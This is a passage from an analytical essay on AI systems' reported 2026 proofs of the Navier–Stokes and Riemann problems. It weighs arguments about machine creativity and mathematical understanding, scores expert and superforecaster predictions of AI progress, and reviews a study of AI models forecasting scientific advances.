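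No result meets the requirement that the AI system choose the problem. Even in August, according to Claude's own paper, Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation", although Anthropic describes his later messages as mostly encouragement. Claude did prove something he hadn't asked for. Following a promising side result, as scientists often do, is a modest form of choosing a problem, but Claude wouldn't have been working on the zeros without Sumner's instruction.

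Passing the test would be strong evidence of creativity, but a creative system could easily fail it. Deutsch thinks that all people are universal explainers, yet almost none of them has solved a problem like quantum gravity. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether the 2026 proofs have changed his view.

### Sutton on imitation and discovery

Rich Sutton argued in a June 2026 speech that ordinary generative AI can't do real science, even though his Bitter Lesson favours general methods that use more compute. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarises his reasoning. Such a system learns to produce things that resemble its examples. Good output is usually due to good examples, and the system can't tell whether truly new output is any good.

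Sutton thinks that to make discoveries, a system has to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the ones that work. Generative AI can produce variations, but without evaluation its good ideas get lost among the bad ones.

Sutton doesn't apply this argument to every system that contains a language model. He said that AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes and runs programs, are among those "capable of true creativity and true discovery". They can check a step or run a program, then build on what passes. The systems behind the 2026 proofs had the same advantage. OpenAI's agents could run code, Claude's copies searched for counterexamples to one another's arguments, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had told Roytburg that language models couldn't yet write a long, delicate proof because they fill gaps with plausible-sounding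 text. A checker catches this fault, so Sutton's argument gives a reason to count these results as discoveries, although critics of AI could easily quote it against them.

There is also evidence from physics that AI systems do more than imitate. Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected research problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent of them, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because they were unpublished. But it may still have relied on familiar methods, and someone already knew that each problem could be solved.

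Sutton's three steps are very close to Popper's conjecture and criticism, which Deutsch accepts as the way knowledge grows. Deutsch denies that developers can automate the criticism, because in specifying which explanations are acceptable they would already be doing the work of finding one. The Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample within mathematics. Lean's library already contained an agreed statement of the hypothesis, so anyone could specify what would count as a proof, but this had brought nobody closer to finding one.

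His argument holds up better in physics. Oppenheim points out that physicists have nothing like Lean to check new theories. An experiment can refute a theory, but it may take years, and in quantum gravity nobody can yet do most of the relevant experiments. If AI systems create knowledge only where a quick and reliable check exists, scaling has produced only a limited kind of creativity. That limit may loosen as people find ways to check more things, but more compute alone won't provide those checks.

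### Proof and understanding

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 60,000 pages long when Alpöge released it, and nobody could read it in the usual sense. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had first said 250,000 pages and later called that figure a joke.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI "proof" in the title lacks what has made proofs valuable. Mathematicians have always been able to understand a proof and share its ideas, which then lead to further mathematics. A proof also lets readers see for themselves that a statement is true. Mathematicians usually trust an informal proof because they could in principle turn it into a formal one, with every step spelled out. AI systems now produce the formal version first, and De Toffoli and Duede think this should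 make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

Those who call the result "empty" are right that something is missing, but the word goes too far. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those results now hold without that assumption. Anyone with a suitable computer can also rerun the checks rather than take Anthropic's word for it, though doing so doesn't show why the hypothesis is true.

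Even if nobody understands an AI proof when it is released, people may understand it a month later. Luke Sernau and collaborators have cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, and VentureBeat reports that the first readable explanations began to appear within a week. Explanations of the Jacobian counterexample came even sooner.

De Toffoli and Duede are mainly concerned with what people understand, whereas Deutsch's argument is about whether an AI created an explanation. The answers can differ, because a proof might contain a deep idea that no person can follow, or be easy to follow but only a dull list of cases. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as an open question whether AI can provide understanding at all. The best way to find out whether these proofs contain explanatory knowledge is to extract their ideas and see whether mathematicians can use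 them elsewhere. If the chain of theta lifts helps solve other problems, it will be hard to deny that Claude's suggestion was explanatory knowledge.

Tao's opinions show why each result needs its own assessment. He said that an AI solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems felt like the work of "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test". The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports this remark and adds that later results were sometimes more impressive. Tao's comment on the Jacobian example suggests that the AI did more than recall what it had memorised, since there was no known example to memorise.

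### Who asks the questions

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) accepts that the mathematical results are a real achievement but thinks they mean little for the rest of science. He writes that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. He also compares mathematics to chess, because both follow formal rules, whereas scientists can't derive mountains, life or societies from axioms and have to discover that they exist before trying to explain them.

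The comparison with chess explains too little, because formal rules make it easy to check a proof but not to find one. Tao's remark about brute force also applies here. Frank's point about the other sciences is stronger, and the weakness of the quantum gravity paper is consistent with it.

Deutsch's point about who set the problems is true of all three results, but it would also apply to many famous human proofs. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, and nobody denies that Wiles was creative. A long proof also requires setting many smaller problems, and Claude evidently set some of those. Deutsch could answer that Wiles, who had loved the theorem since childhood, at least chose to spend years on it without anyone telling him to keep going.

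After the Riemann proof, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI isn't truly creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that AI could hardly have met the new standard yet, because an open problem takes years to gain such prestige and AI has been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

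His charge is fair against anyone who set the standard after seeing the proof, but not against Deutsch, who had made the choice of problem part of his view of intelligence more than a year earlier. It also doesn't rebut Buzzard, who said in July that people had tried to get machines to ask mathematical questions and that "they're abysmal". The machines' questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. An expert can recognise such questions within minutes, without waiting to see whether they become famous.

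In *mathematics and compounding* (Davies, 2026), Dan Davies, who writes about economics, considers finding new problems the hardest part of mathematics. He doubts that machines can take it over in any way that would matter to us. If their questions went beyond human understanding, he argues, we would read that one company's model had solved another model's conjecture and understand neither the conjecture nor the solution. But this argument applies only to questions that people can't follow. To judge the questions they can follow, a number theorist could mix an AI's questions with some from colleagues, hide who wrote each one, and ask other experts which they would like to work on.

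## Whether recent AI discoveries were foreseen

Several groups of forecasters published probabilities or dates for an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem before there was one. Comparing these forecasts with what happened is a more direct test of whether people can forecast new knowledge than the record of solar prices is, because a proof of an open problem is clearly new knowledge.

### The forecasts on record

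The largest group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. They asked the experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six open Millennium problems, and 277 answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 percent and another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

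The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Their median for 2030 was almost identical to the experts'. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave very different probabilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*: 2 percent by 2027, 40 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040.

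A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast the most. In January 2025 Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. But in June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

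Users of the forecasting site Metaculus answered several related questions. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) was one of the earliest, and by November 2025 users put the probability at 38 percent. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) was stricter, requiring that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof.

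| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert, August–September 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Mayland | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind and its partners solve one | About mid-2026 |
| Metaculus users, November 2025 | Anyone solves the next problem | Median September 2031 |
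| Metaculus users, November 2025 | Anyone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
| Metaculus users, June 2026 | An independent AI solves a problem and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035 |

OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, less than a year after the panel's survey closed. Hassabis's predicted date was only about two months too early, though a different company solved the problem. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. The Metaculus date for that proof was 33 years too late, but only 21 people had forecast the remaining problems.

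Forecasters also hardly changed their minds as the event approached. In August 2025, the median answer to Metaculus's question about an independent AI was August 2035. By June 2026, the median date was four months later, even though AI had become much better at mathematics. Only 17 or 18 people had answered, so the small shift means little, but the median had not moved sharply towards 2026.

### What counts as a solution

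These forecasts look worse than they were because some of them concern the Clay Mathematics Institute's verdict as well as the mathematics. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) normally requires a solution to be published in a refereed journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof, before the institute may appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. The Poincaré conjecture was the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, and the prize came more than seven years after the proof.

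Mayland put his 2027 forecast close to zero because of these rules. The institute could recognise a solution by the end of 2027 only if a journal had published it by the end of 2025. Experts with low forecasts often gave the same reason.

Suppose an expert expected a proof to be recognized three years after it appeared. A 20 percent chance of recognition by the end of 2030 then implies a 20 percent chance of a proof by the end of 2027, or about 9 percent for the year after the survey if the chance is spread evenly over time. Without the delay, the same answer implies only about 4 percent for that year. So the rules could roughly double the probability that the median expert in effect gave to what happened, and they would raise Mayland's probability from about 9 to 20 percent.

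But the median expert probably didn't apply the rules strictly. Anyone who did would have given almost no chance for 2027, and the median was 10 percent. The rules also can't explain why a quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less for 2040, because refereeing would add only a few years.

The panel's wording is looser than Mayland's reading. It requires credible reports from the Clay Institute "that a solution has been found" and doesn't mention a prize. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's proof, said the problem had "apparently been settled" but called the institute's process for judging solutions "deliberately unhurried". If that announcement is enough, the answer for 2027 is already yes, and Mayland's 2 percent forecast was the worst of his three. If the panel waits for a prize, the answer will be no for 2027 and could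 also be no for 2030.

Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the prizes were still unclaimed in early December and that OpenAI has said it won't seek one. A prize for Navier–Stokes by the end of 2030 would normally require a journal to publish the proof by the end of 2028. A prize for the Riemann proof could take longer, because the proof came without an ordinary paper. The institute can relax its publication rules if experts advise that a solution is probably correct.

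### What one event can show

Forecasters usually compare their results by squared error, which they call the Brier score. Lower scores are better. If the answer for 2030 turns out to be yes, the median expert and Mayland score

(0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 and (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36

Both are worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50 percent. If the answer is no, the median expert does better, scoring 0.04 against 0.16.

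A bad score on one event doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable. Events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20 percent chance happen a fifth of the time, and the forecaster scores 0.64 on each one that does. The outcome favours Mayland over the median expert, because he gave it twice the probability. It is fairly weak evidence, though: someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour Mayland's number by two to one.

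The panel's 277 answers all concern one event. It would be much easier to judge a forecast using 50 unrelated events. If the true chance of each was 20 percent, about 10 should happen, and 20 or more would be very unlikely. The solutions to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis don't provide two independent tests, because the same rapid improvement in AI lay behind both.

Low forecasts have also been right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), Metaculus users gave AI a 1 percent chance of solving one before July 2025, and it didn't. Judging forecasters only by the 2026 proofs would reward those who always expect a breakthrough.

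### The wider record

We need more events to tell whether forecasters tend to underestimate AI. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their forecasts with the results of the first 38 questions settled.

The participants badly underestimated progress in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and AI experts 8.6 percent. AI also did better than they expected on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading. On average across all four results, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent.

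If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' combined probability for them would have been about 1 in 32,000. But one mistake about the general pace of AI could cause all four errors, so the results were clearly related and the real odds were much less extreme. The participants also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

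Individual participants couldn't beat a simple program that continued the current trend in each quantity. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that the combined forecasts were better than the program's. This supports extrapolating from trends, though the program did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

A later survey produced better forecasts. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress over the year, and Epoch AI helped analyse their answers. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

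| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
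| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The participants forecast test scores fairly well, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. The revenue figure they started from was several months old, which explains only part of that error. They may have forecast scores better because benchmarks have clear past data. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts, partly because some participants didn't extend the existing trend.

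Accuracy about next year's benchmarks doesn't show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants who expected it after 2030 forecast the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. So although the survey suggests that, taken naively, these accurate forecasts put human-level AI on track for 2030, the participants' median date, its results are a reason not to draw that conclusion. The 2022 tournament similarly found no link between short-term accuracy and people's views on long-term risks.

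### A forecast nearly overtaken in weeks

The expert panel forecast AI's 80 percent time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours.

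On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The forecasts imply a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate. AI Futures Project was already using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in April, which would have put the horizon at 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. So the median expert's forecast was close to an extrapolation of METR's original trend, which had already become steeper.

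Later figures suggest that even the faster forecast was too low. If the 80 percent horizon grew after 8 May at METR's November rate, doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December. Naam's rough conversion from the Epoch index gives 26.7 hours in September, and the panel's forecast could be right only if that estimate were more than seven times too high.

The median expert also gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with an 80 percent success rate by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave even odds of this by 2028. If Naam's figure is even roughly correct, AI reached that level about four months after they answered.

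### Did any of these forecasts use compute?

The Forecasting Research Institute grouped the experts' reasons for their Millennium forecasts under seven headings, none of which was growth in compute, though some experts may have had compute growth in mind when they wrote about AI's general progress. Experts with high forecasts cited Hassabis's remark, AI's results in mathematics competitions and the ability to check proofs, while those with low forecasts cited the prize rules, the small number of problems solved so far and the need for "deep conceptual breakthroughs".

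Mayland considered scaling only as a reason he might be wrong, since it might bring less progress than he expected. He also relied on how often such problems had been solved before. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems since 2000. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of another by the end of 2030 was about 18 percent, close to the panel's median. Mayland preferred to count from when each problem first arose, on average about 100 years ago. That gives one solution in a combined 700 years, or a chance of only about 4 percent that any of the remaining six will be solved within five years. The first estimate is more than four times the second, and neither accounts for AI.

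The benchmark and horizon forecasts were based mostly on trends over time. None of these forecasters based a forecast on computing power, so the 2026 proofs don't directly test that kind of forecast.

One disagreement among the experts bears on the case for scaling. Most experts with high forecasts thought modest improvements to existing language models, along with proof-checking tools and human help, would be enough. Many with low forecasts thought AI would need an entirely new design. The solutions came from language models working with code and a proof checker, which is much closer to what the experts with high forecasts expected.

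### The date without the content

Hassabis named roughly the right date, and the press worked out which problem he meant. His own company was helping with the attempt to solve it, so his forecast drew on the kind of inside knowledge that Popper's argument allows for.

OpenAI's agents solved the problem with a different method from the one he knew about, by extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work on layered flows. Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025) describes the earlier approach, in which a team partly from Google DeepMind trained neural networks to find where the equations of fluid flow break down. Experts on the panel likewise suggested that Navier–Stokes might suit AI because computers could explore it numerically. Some forecasters therefore picked the right problem, but for a reason that had little to do with how it was solved.

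Even people following the problem closely could misjudge how near a proof was. Three months before the proof, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* on new results that challenged AI's promise for the problem and suggested "a more human path forward".

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their method, so a specialist could have predicted the proof's general approach. But anyone who could have described the missing last step in 2025 would have had the proof. This fits Popper's argument well, and shows that a discovery's content can become partly predictable as other people publish the ideas behind it.

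The most successful forecast about the Riemann hypothesis gave no date. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve it. He bet on AI, and said that if anything happened soon, AI would be involved. He could make this forecast without knowing about theta lifts, because it relied only on the belief that AI's abilities were changing faster than those of human mathematicians, who had been working on the problem since 1859.

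Forecasters can also be scored only on questions that somebody thought to ask. The panel's question listed six famous problems, so it covered the solution to Navier–Stokes but not the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

### AI models as forecasters of science

If AI can make discoveries, it might also predict them better than people can, but an early sign wasn't encouraging. In Opper's *Will an LLM solve any Millennium Math problem before 2035?*, six AI models all answered no. The reason Grok 4.1 Fast gave was that ten years was too short for problems mathematicians had long failed to solve.

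In May, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, published a much larger test. They collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and turned them into questions for six models. They scored each model mainly on advances that appeared after its training data ended. The strongest, GPT-5.4, gave these results:

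| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a described advance will happen | 49% correct | 50% by guessing |
| Pick the method that will work from four options | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Propose a method, scored on how well it matches the real one | 3.3 out of 10 | No other model did better |
| Say when the advance will appear | Typically 6.5 months too late | Always giving the average date did better |

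The second and third rows show the difference between recognising an idea and producing one. In the multiple-choice task, the options included a right answer written by someone who already knew the discovery. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own method, it usually gave a plausible one that differed from what scientists went on to do. One question concerned a way to strengthen opioid painkillers without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong mechanism even though the right one was among the options, and it predicted the advance for November 2029, almost four years later than it appeared.

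The first row is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.4 scored about 50 percent on advances from before its training data ended, hardly better than on later ones. Some questions describe a real advance and others a slightly altered version of one, so the model may have trouble telling the two apart even when no forecasting is required.

The late dates are also partly a result of how the researchers chose the events. Every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026, about seven months after GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. Forecasts that sensibly allowed for some advances taking years would therefore look too late. Judging forecasts of the Millennium problems only once they are solved creates the same bias.

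In a small comparison, people correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73 percent of the time, against 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was already two years old, the advances were all in AI, and some participants may have partly remembered published results, though Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised.

The researchers also let models search the web, first only for pages published before their training data ended, then for later pages too. On questions about dates, the earlier pages raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the later ones raised it by another 0.44. Most of the information GPT-5.4 needed to date these advances was published only after its training data ended.
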